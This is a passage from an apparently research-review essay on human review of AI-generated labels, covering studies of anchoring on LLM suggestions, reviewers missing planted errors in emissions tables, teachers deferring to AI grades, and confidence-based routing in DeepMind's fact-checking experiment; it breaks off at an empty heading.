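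Berzak and colleagues also tested which labels were better. Where the reference sets differed, a student who had not worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing their source. The students preferred the human-based labels to the parser-based ones 57–64% of the time. This rose to 74–85% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and fell to 52–58% when both parsers had given the same answer. Anchoring therefore lowered label quality most where only one parser had made the mistake.

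The MIT experiment had no such comparison. It also could not count errors directly, as the Munich experiment could, because its task had no right answers. The control group's labels are only the opinions of crowdworkers, so a shift away from them towards GPT-4's does not prove error. The suggestions may even have clarified the task, since people new to a codebook with 20 themes will probably overlook some, and a list can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts for characteristics of the speaker, annotators working through large batches rarely applied a wrong label but often missed about half of the right ones. The project measured this on items selected because of disagreements, so annotators probably missed fewer labels elsewhere.

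The MIT scores could mean that the AI suggestions clarified the task or that workers simply followed them. If GPT-4's and Llama's suggestions both helped workers find the same, better set of labels, and each model scored 0.79 against it, then the models would score about 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62 against each other, as long as their mistakes were unrelated. Schroeder and colleagues found that score. But each model could also have scored 0.79 because its group of workers followed its suggestions. Scoring Llama against the labels of workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions would help distinguish the two explanations. Llama should do about as well as GPT-4 if the suggestions clarified the task, and much worse if workers simply followed GPT-4.

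Highlighting the suggested options gave workers the same information as listing them, but made workers more likely to adopt a suggestion unanimously. This suggests that anchoring caused at least some of the shift, though the evidence is not conclusive because some workers may have ignored the list.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) shows why human labels may not deserve to be the standard. Three trained people and five LLMs labelled teachers' messages to an AI system using a 72-item codebook. The overlap between two sets of labels (the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. An education researcher with teaching experience compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had made them, and preferred the human set in 51.5% of the decided cases. That is indistinguishable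 from chance, even though the lower overlap would usually be taken to mean that the models did worse.

How often the researcher sided with the models depended on the category and the model. When people and models disagreed about whether a message concerned literacy skills, the researcher upheld 61% of the labels that only a model had applied and 30% of those that only a person had applied. For support adapted to students' different levels, the figures were 27% and 86%. Most categories had few such comparisons, and a different expert might have decided differently. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels to people's 59% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o's, so following a recent model's suggestions may do less harm than following GPT-4's.

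A project can use the same method to test whether assisted review improves its own labels. People label some items both with and without suggestions, and an expert then chooses between the two versions without knowing which is which.

### Experts and AI suggestions

*The LLM Effect*, an earlier study (Choi and colleagues, 2024), suggests that AI suggestions can influence experts too. Experts assigned topics to documents about AI policy in India, and their agreement with the model rose from 43.9% when they worked alone to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. They also worked faster with the suggestions. Crowdworkers may still be easier to influence, because experts know the subject and have more reason to trust their own judgment.

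*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design for six analysts, who assigned topics to improvement plans written by American school principals. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised the analysts' agreement with it from 54.6% to 73.4%. Warning them about anchoring and asking them to be sceptical lowered that agreement only to 71.4%. Agreement between analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.57 to 0.71.

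AI suggestions may also narrow what people look for. Before assigning topics, the analysts had listed possible topics in pairs. The pair without AI proposed 15, a pair that had seen the AI's list proposed eight, and a pair that had seen it with a warning proposed 11. With only two people in each condition, these differences could come from the analysts themselves. But five of the 13 topics on the final list, including attendance, were missing from the AI's list, so a team that relied on it could have missed them.

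Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts used each topic, which seems to conflict with the MIT result. But they had only 12 plans for this part of the study, so their estimates were imprecise. In the MIT experiment, "Basing decisions on data" rose from 2% to 9.5% of the quotes. A rise of that size would not have been statistically significant for most of the topics in Akter and colleagues' study.

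*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) did find such a change. The same people labelled comments about the housing market first on their own and then by correcting an LLM's labels. In the second round they agreed much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. Practice may explain some of the extra agreement, since the round with AI came second.

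A study of video annotation is a partial exception. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 people to mark when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and to label each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. When people had AI proposals to edit, they worked 23% faster and agreed more, but the variety of their labels barely changed. They seem to have used the proposals mainly for timing and kept their own interpretations. The study was small, with an average of three people per video in each condition, and Gutiérrez and colleagues do not rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

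### Disagreement as information

The reason people disagreed determines whether it matters that suggestions reduce disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* distinguishes differences in what people believe the right label to be from inconsistency in how they express those beliefs. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. The paper cites a study that found such variation in at least 20% of the data, even though the task was one researchers had once considered objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

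*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines annotation errors, by contrast, as labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or misunderstanding the instructions. AI suggestions can reduce both errors and real variation. A suggestion corrects an error if it helps a worker notice a theme they had overlooked. But if three out of five people adopt a reading only because the AI suggested it, the labels lose information about how people understand the text. The agreement score rises in both cases, so it cannot show which has happened.

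A project may need that information to compare how different groups read the same text or to train a model that recognises contested cases. Many datasets lack it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that major public preference datasets contain either one person's choice for each comparison or a single consensus label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) advises against assuming from the start that differences between labels are either all useful information or all noise.

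### Why one reviewer is not enough for ambiguous items

Selective review makes this problem more pressing because it often sends people the items they disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts on which the LLMs disagreed. A project that sends such a text to one expert will record that expert's answer as the correct label, although a second expert would often choose a different one.

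Suppose the label is yes or no, and experts split in the same proportion on each of these texts. If two experts agree 60% of the time, about 72% of experts hold the majority view, since 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.6. A single reviewer will then give the minority answer on about 28% of the texts, with no way to tell from the data which ones. The majority vote of three reviewers matches the majority view among experts about 81% of the time, and that of five reviewers about 87%.

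Measuring how divided people are takes more labels than finding the majority view. With five reviewers, the standard error of the share who say yes is

√(0.72 × 0.28/5) ≈ 20 percentage points,

which is too large to distinguish a close split from near agreement on a particular text. But if a project only needs to know how contested a whole category is, it can collect a few labels on each of many texts and average the results.

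Showing the AI's label to a single reviewer is especially risky for ambiguous items. The reviewer has little reason in the text to reject a plausible suggestion, and a single label can't show that people disagree about the item. It would be safer to have several people label these items without seeing the AI's label, even if the budget then covers fewer of them.

The project can also benefit from the AI's reminders by showing people its suggestions after they have given their own labels, as *WhoSaidIt* does. Keeping both the initial and final labels lets the project see how often people changed their minds, but it should use only the initial labels to evaluate the AI.

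## The Munich experiment: reviewers who miss AI errors in emissions tables

Beck and colleagues, from LMU Munich and the University of Maryland, studied assisted review on a task that, unlike the MIT one, had right answers. They showed 2,784 people figures from company reports, told them that an AI had extracted the figures, and asked whether each one was correct. The researchers had actually picked every figure themselves and planted the errors, so they knew which figures reviewers should reject.

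### The task and the planted errors

Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in three categories called scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain. A report often lists several scopes and years in one table. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The screen always showed the rules for a valid figure, such as that it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

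The tables and their reference labels came from *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 extracted figures from 139 reports and two trained non-experts checked them independently. If the two disagreed about any figure in a report, or marked one as unclear, the whole report went to experts. This happened with 56 reports.

The planted errors imitated mistakes that GPT-4 had made in the earlier project. Some figures were misspelled, for example with two digits confused. Others came from the wrong year or scope. The rest looked plausible but broke one of the rules.

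The participants were crowdworkers in the United States. The experiment varied three conditions at random:

- whether people who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus.

Everyone then saw the same suggestions for the other seven tables, four of them wrong and three right. Only these seven counted towards the results.

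### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Beck and colleagues measured undercorrection and overcorrection separately:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted/all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected/all right suggestions

If U is the undercorrection rate, O the overcorrection rate and p the share of suggestions that are wrong, a reviewer's accuracy is

1 − p × U − (1 − p) × O.

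Accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the reviewer. Someone who rejected every suggestion in the Munich experiment would have scored 57%, because four of the seven were wrong, but would score only 10% in a project where the AI was wrong 10% of the time. The two separate rates are more useful for predicting how a reviewer will do in other projects.

The experiment measured whether people noticed an error, not whether they corrected it. A participant who rejected a wrong figure but replaced it with another wrong one still counted as correct. The share of errors caught is therefore an upper limit on d, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong label.

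### Which errors people missed

How often people judged a suggestion correctly depended heavily on what they had to know.

| Suggestion | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelled number | 82% |
| Wrong: figure from another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: figure that broke the rules | 31% |
| Right: BlackBerry's Scope 2 figure | 21% |

People could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the AI's figure with the table, but to find the third they had to understand the rules. BlackBerry's figure was difficult for a similar reason. A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the local electricity grid or from those of the suppliers it has contracts with. The AI's figure was right, but people had to know the difference between the two methods to recognise this, and 79% rejected it.

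Lack of knowledge is a better explanation for the two low scores than simple deference to the AI. Someone who doesn't understand a rule may accept a figure that breaks it and reject one that follows it. Deference cannot explain both scores, because people who deferred would have accepted BlackBerry's figure.

The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions. Some people who accepted a wrong figure might have chosen the same one without the suggestion, so the missed errors do not directly measure automation bias.

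### What this means for sending people the hardest items

Selective review depends on people being able to fix the items they are sent. Suppose a project sends crowdworkers 1,000 figures, and the AI got 400 of them wrong. If all the figures depend on a difficult rule, and people do as badly as they did in Munich, they will catch 124 of the wrong figures and reject 474 of the right ones. Even if they fix every error they catch, replacing the right figures they reject with wrong ones will leave the batch with 350 more errors than it started with.

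The outcome would be much better for errors visible in the table. The overall accuracy in the experiment suggests that people wrongly rejected the other two right figures only about 10% of the time, assuming the four wrong figures were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule. With 400 visible errors in 1,000 figures, they would catch about 320 and reject about 60 right figures, leaving about 260 fewer errors.

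The result for difficult rules comes from very few tables, probably just BlackBerry's and one from the airline JetBlue, so the exact numbers will not apply elsewhere. But the danger is real for projects that use model confidence to choose what people check, since a model may well be least confident where the rules are hardest to apply. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, Beck (2025) concludes that such errors need expert review.

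The project that supplied the tables showed experts the items on which non-experts disagreed. This catches an error only if at least one non-expert notices it. If each of two crowdworkers had a 69% chance of accepting a figure that broke the rules, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it 48% of the time. Both would accept a misspelled number only 3% of the time. The project's non-experts had attended two training meetings and could also flag unclear figures, so they probably did better. Still, a project that relies on agreement should have experts check a random sample of the items on which the non-experts agreed.

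### Using planted errors in a real project

A project can estimate d for its own reviewers by mixing some deliberately wrong labels into their work and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 9 percentage points.

Labels known to be correct can measure overcorrection in the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest placing such tests throughout a task and perhaps adapting the rest of the task to the results.

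The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. A project that planted only misspelled numbers would have estimated d at 82% for the Munich participants, although they caught less than a third of the errors that involved the rules. It is better to collect real AI mistakes from a random audit, sort them by type and report a separate catch rate for each type.

The frequency of errors may also matter. In the Munich experiment, either four or seven of the ten suggestions were wrong, depending on the condition. Errors that frequent give reviewers good reason to keep looking, and they might become less careful if they found only one in every 50 items. The experiment was also short. A real reviewer may check hundreds of items in a day, and fatigue could lower the catch rate.

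### When reporting an error takes more work

Accepting a figure took one click. For half of the participants, rejecting it also meant finding the correct figure and typing it in. Survey researchers had already found that people give an answer less often once they learn that it leads to the extra work of follow-up questions.

Here too, people who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions overall than people who only had to click, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

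It is unclear whether the requirement improved accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.028) but not in a regression that controlled for people's demographics, attitudes and time spent. But the requirement made people spend longer on the task, according to Beck's thesis, so controlling for time might have removed part of a real effect.

BlackBerry's table could also explain the difference. Most people wrongly rejected that figure, so anything that discouraged rejection would have improved their score on it. A gain of 14 percentage points on one of the seven tables would raise the average by two points.

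Overcorrection may have fallen because people avoided the extra work by accepting figures they doubted, or because they looked for the correct figure, found that the AI's was right and changed their answer. The second explanation does not account for the rise in undercorrection, so at least some people probably avoided the work.

The value of the requirement depends on which mistakes are more common and more harmful. If most of the AI's labels are right, a reviewer who rejects fewer of them could improve the data even while missing a few more errors. If a missed error is dangerous, the requirement is a bad idea. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the suggestions and another could correct the rejected ones, so that reporting an error doesn't create extra work for the person who reports it. A project could also ask reviewers to type the figure for every table, even when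 they agree with the AI. Accepting and rejecting a label would then take equal effort, but checking would take more work overall.

### Early mistakes and bonuses

Whether the first three AI suggestions were right or wrong had no clear effect on how people reviewed later ones. Undercorrection, overcorrection and accuracy were similar in the two groups. Beck and colleagues had expected first impressions to matter, because three right suggestions might lead people to trust the AI and three wrong ones might make them suspicious.

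One possible reason is that people judged each table on its merits. Another is that some never realised the early suggestions were wrong, since they apparently had to spot the errors themselves. The result therefore does not show how reviewers would react if they were told the AI had just made three mistakes.

The bonus had no clear effect either. It was worth £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only one participant in ten could win it. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked better, but people who did not know how Scope 2 emissions are calculated would probably still have misjudged BlackBerry's figure.

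In Beck's thesis, requiring people to supply a correct figure reduced rejections more among those who could win the bonus. This is odd, because a reward for accuracy should have made them less inclined to avoid work. The result comes from a regression that included interactions between the conditions. The later version of the study reports that including such interactions did not meaningfully change its main findings, so the result may have been chance.

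Review time was a better predictor of missed errors, but only among the fastest participants. In the thesis's regression, the fastest quarter had 1.7 to 1.9 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, compared with each of the slower quarters, which hardly differed from one another. A project might therefore check the work of very fast reviewers more closely, but it has little reason to push everyone else to slow down. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, so a long pause did not indicate an error.

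### Reviewers' attitudes to AI

A week before the main task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation. Only 1,230 of them went on to check the tables, alongside 1,554 people who had not taken the survey. Among the surveyed participants, those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

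Sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in education, patience or knowledge of the subject, and any of these could explain the result because the comparison was not randomised. Making reviewers more sceptical would therefore not necessarily make them more accurate.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but the regression table in the thesis gives less support to this claim. The half of participants with more favourable attitudes had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than the other half. The difference between the fastest quarter and the others was larger, as were some differences between ethnic groups.

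The sceptics' advantage also depends on the high error rate in the experiment. Suppose, roughly in line with the thesis's regression, that sceptics accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 35% of right ones, while enthusiasts accept 37% and reject 32%. The table shows how accurate each group would be at different error rates.

| Share of AI suggestions that are wrong | Sceptics | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
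| 57%, as in the experiment | 68% | 65% |
| 30% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% |

On these assumptions, sceptics review better only when the AI is wrong more than 30% of the time. The AI may be wrong that often on the items that selective review sends to people, even if it is right about most of the others. Sceptics might also be better at lower error rates if accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

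Beck and colleagues advise projects to recruit varied reviewers and, where possible, measure their relevant attitudes. They also worry that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they check their own systems. Planting errors would test reviewers more directly than a survey, because it measures how many mistakes they catch rather than a trait that may be related to catching them.

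### Teachers reviewing grades from an AI or a colleague

The Munich experiment presented every suggestion with the words "according to the AI", so it could not show whether people would have treated a colleague's suggestions differently. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which ones were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had. For half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested one was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested one was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the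 fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's grade. The raw averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient grades, the source made no statistically significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the results support.

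The error in the suggested grade mattered more than the grade's source. A teacher who counted the right answers would have had a distance of 0, but the average was between 1.4 and 1.9 points even when the grade came from a colleague. Anchoring on the suggested 5 probably explains much of this, but there was no group without a suggested grade for comparison. Some teachers may also have had reasons not to grade by counting alone, since several commented that grades should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life.

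The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. This fits the Munich finding that people who favour AI miss more of its errors, but the estimates for the different groups overlapped, so the comparison is weak.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh grades because they thought the AI was competent. The researchers attribute 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap. The teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both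 harsh and lenient grades.

At the end, the teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade students at an average of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. Reviewers who say they distrust AI may therefore still fail to correct its mistakes.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Other experiments have found that people gave machine advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no average improvement in their performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped.

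Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar tendency in online fact-checking, mainly because people overestimated their own accuracy and less because they underestimated the AI's. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore overrule the AI too readily on one item and accept its answer too readily on another, and a single measure of trust would not show either problem.

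How far a reviewer should trust the AI depends on which items they receive. Suppose there are two possible labels, a reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%.

When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer should usually defer to the AI. But if the project sends people only items on which the AI is right 60% of the time, and the reviewer is still right on 70% of these, the probability that the AI is right in a disagreement falls to 39%. A reviewer who knows only that the AI is 90% accurate overall would then defer to it far too often.

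## The Google DeepMind experiment: fact-checking what the AI rater is unsure of

Routing sends reviewers the items on which the AI is least reliable, so an AI suggestion that would help them on other items may mislead them on these. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied routing and assistance together. They had an AI annotator, which they call an AI rater, check facts, sent people the sentences where its confidence was low, and tested which parts of its output to show the reviewers.

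### The task and the AI rater

The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled every sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

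The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on human-written examples of fact-checking. It handled each sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain whether the quotes support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

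A program ran this procedure 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate and 13 call it inaccurate, the confidence is 0.61. The score can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

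CoAnnotating relied on rewording the prompt to get different answers. The AI rater in this experiment instead ran new searches each time and could find different evidence, so its verdicts had more room to vary. This may be one reason its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

### What routing gained

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues also had 475 crowdworkers check the sentences without AI help, an average of 5.5 per sentence. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. A project that had to use a single source for every sentence should therefore have chosen the AI.

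Routing still helped because the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence fell. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right on 60.5%, or about 169, and the majority vote on 71.3%, or about 200. Replacing the AI's labels with people's on these sentences gains about 30 right labels. The effect on overall accuracy is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

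= 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

which lifts the total from 87.7% to 89.3%.

At 5.5 judgments per sentence, people made about 1,540 judgments to gain 30 correct labels. The workers averaged about 25 judgments an hour, so each extra correct label took roughly two hours of work. That could be worthwhile for a benchmark that developers will use for years, but probably not for a large set of training data. Using a single reviewer per sentence would take far less work but gain only about 19 correct labels, based on a later round in which individual workers without AI help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences.

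Routing also left most of the AI's errors unreviewed. The AI mislabelled about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 that nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### What reviewers should see

Jain and colleagues next divided crowdworkers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from its search results alone to the full output with verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw a "debate", which paired an AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was inaccurate. Everyone who saw AI output also read warnings that it could be misleading.

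The table shows how often individual workers in three of the groups were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last column compares their accuracy with that of the AI's labels.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 | Right labels gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 19 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 36 |
| Evidence, explanations and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 26 |

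(The 45% follows from the other two percentages in its row.)

Explanations with verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but they made workers much less likely to correct it when it was wrong. Workers would have corrected about 68 of the AI's 111 errors without AI output, compared with about 50 when they saw explanations and verdicts. The benefit on the other sentences slightly outweighed this loss, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

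Showing reviewers quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reviewers who see only the quotes can reach a different conclusion, but adding a verdict and a fluent argument for it gives them a reason to stop looking.

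The search results alone made almost no difference to accuracy (68.7%), although workers spent the most time on them. The AI's selection of quotes therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit. The debate group did worst, at 64.9%, though this was not significantly below the unassisted group. Its members had about twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Every kind of AI output also made workers slower, which raises the cost of each check.

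A bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled workers' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, a far better offer than the bonus in the Munich experiment. With the bonus, unassisted workers were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without it. But workers who saw explanations and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted workers.

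### How strong the case for evidence is

The harm from explanations with verdicts is the clearest result (p < 0.001). The benefit of evidence was also statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it is less certain because it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the nine kinds of AI output had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. The difference between evidence alone (73.3%) and evidence with explanations and verdicts (69.8%) was not statistically significant.

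Two other experiments support the result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking an AI's answers against a document. AI explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss errors, while retrieved passages made them rely on it less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking an AI's verdicts on factual claims overwhelmingly said the evidence was the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge what influences them.

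Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the same fact-checking study, people who saw explanations relied on the AI no more than people who did not. Everyone in that study could also click to open two passages of evidence, which some used to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. But everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, so the study tested only what an explanation adds to a verdict and does not show what happens when the verdict is missing.

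The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the items that people receive. If the percentages in the table held for other items, a worker's accuracy would be

79.3% × a + 64% × (1 − a) with evidence alone,

86% × a + 45% × (1 − a) with explanations and verdicts as well.

Adding the verdicts is better only when a is above about 74%, but above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than a worker with either kind of help. It therefore makes sense to send an item to a single reviewer and show them the verdict only in the narrow range between those values. The numbers would differ on another task, but the conflict would probably remain, because verdicts help most on the items that least need a reviewer.

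### Evidence or practice?

The groups in the ten-way comparison were too small for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 67 more sentences than the AI got right. Combining these votes with the AI's labels for the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance.

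However, the unassisted judgments came from the first round, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the two-point difference could therefore be due to practice.

A third round allows a fairer comparison because Jain and colleagues collected assisted and unassisted judgments at the same time. By then, individual workers without AI help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the less practised workers who had seen evidence. The table shows the overall accuracy of routing in this round, using majority votes.

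| What people saw on the sentences sent to them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, explanations and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, explanations, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, or about four sentences, which could easily be due to chance. Showing the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

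Routing with unassisted people improved from 89.3% in the first round to 90.3% in the third, so practice could account for about half of the gain to 91.3% that the comparison attributes to evidence. This estimate is rough, because the third round had only 3.6 judgments per sentence and its workers had probably had more practice than those who produced the 91.3%. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Some of the improvement may not be learning, since less able workers may have been less likely to return.

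Routing helped more consistently than the assistance did. It was more accurate than the AI alone in every round, including with practised workers who saw no AI output. A project could reasonably show quoted evidence to new reviewers, then test from time to time whether it still helps by withholding it on a random share of items. If reviewers become equally accurate without the evidence, the project can drop it and save reading time.

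### Thresholds chosen in advance

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. Choosing a threshold this way tends to exaggerate the gain, which is why HyPAC sets its thresholds on a separate calibration sample. The exaggeration is probably modest here, because routing beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 0.74, and the best thresholds in the third round, with new human judgments, were between 0.62 and 0.72. But the third round reused the same sentences and AI labels, so it could not show whether the threshold would work on new sentences.

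The 280 sentences are also a small sample. People's advantage of 10.8 percentage points on them has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the true gain in overall accuracy could be from about 0.5 to 2.7 points.

Jain later led two studies that set thresholds on one group of items and tested them on another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, logic, long texts, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly. The best routing rule raised this to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, but the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably.

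The low-confidence questions show why the gain was so small. The AI answered 37.7% of 122 such questions correctly, while the majority vote of unassisted crowdworkers was right on only 28.4%. The DeepMind result depended on people doing better than the AI where its confidence was low, and here they did worse. Many of the questions were hard for everyone, including questions on graduate-level science that crowdworkers could hardly be expected to know.

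In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them related to judging AI behaviour. The majority vote of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78%. Real rules achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, even the best-performing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than giving every item to the better of the two sources.

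Confident mistakes were part of the problem. One dataset asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On each of 39 unsafe tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's label even though people had judged the task correctly.

Routing did work for Sonnet on the task most like DeepMind's, a set of factual questions that people could look up online. People were right on 80.4% of the 240 test questions, Sonnet on 81.2%, and the best routing rule on 86.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash, which was right on 89.2%, the best rule added only 0.4 points. This suggests that routing by confidence helps when people and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and that it helps less as the AI's lead in accuracy grows.

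The two studies also tested other ways of showing AI answers. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues listed three possible answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, so that people would not just take the first. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list.

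The list lowered people's accuracy most on the factual questions, by 26 points. The model that wrote the suggestions could not search the web, unlike the version of Sonnet that people were competing with, so many of its suggestions were presumably wrong. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. They did not test showing people evidence without a verdict, but they name it as a promising next step.

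### Showing people where the AI is unsure

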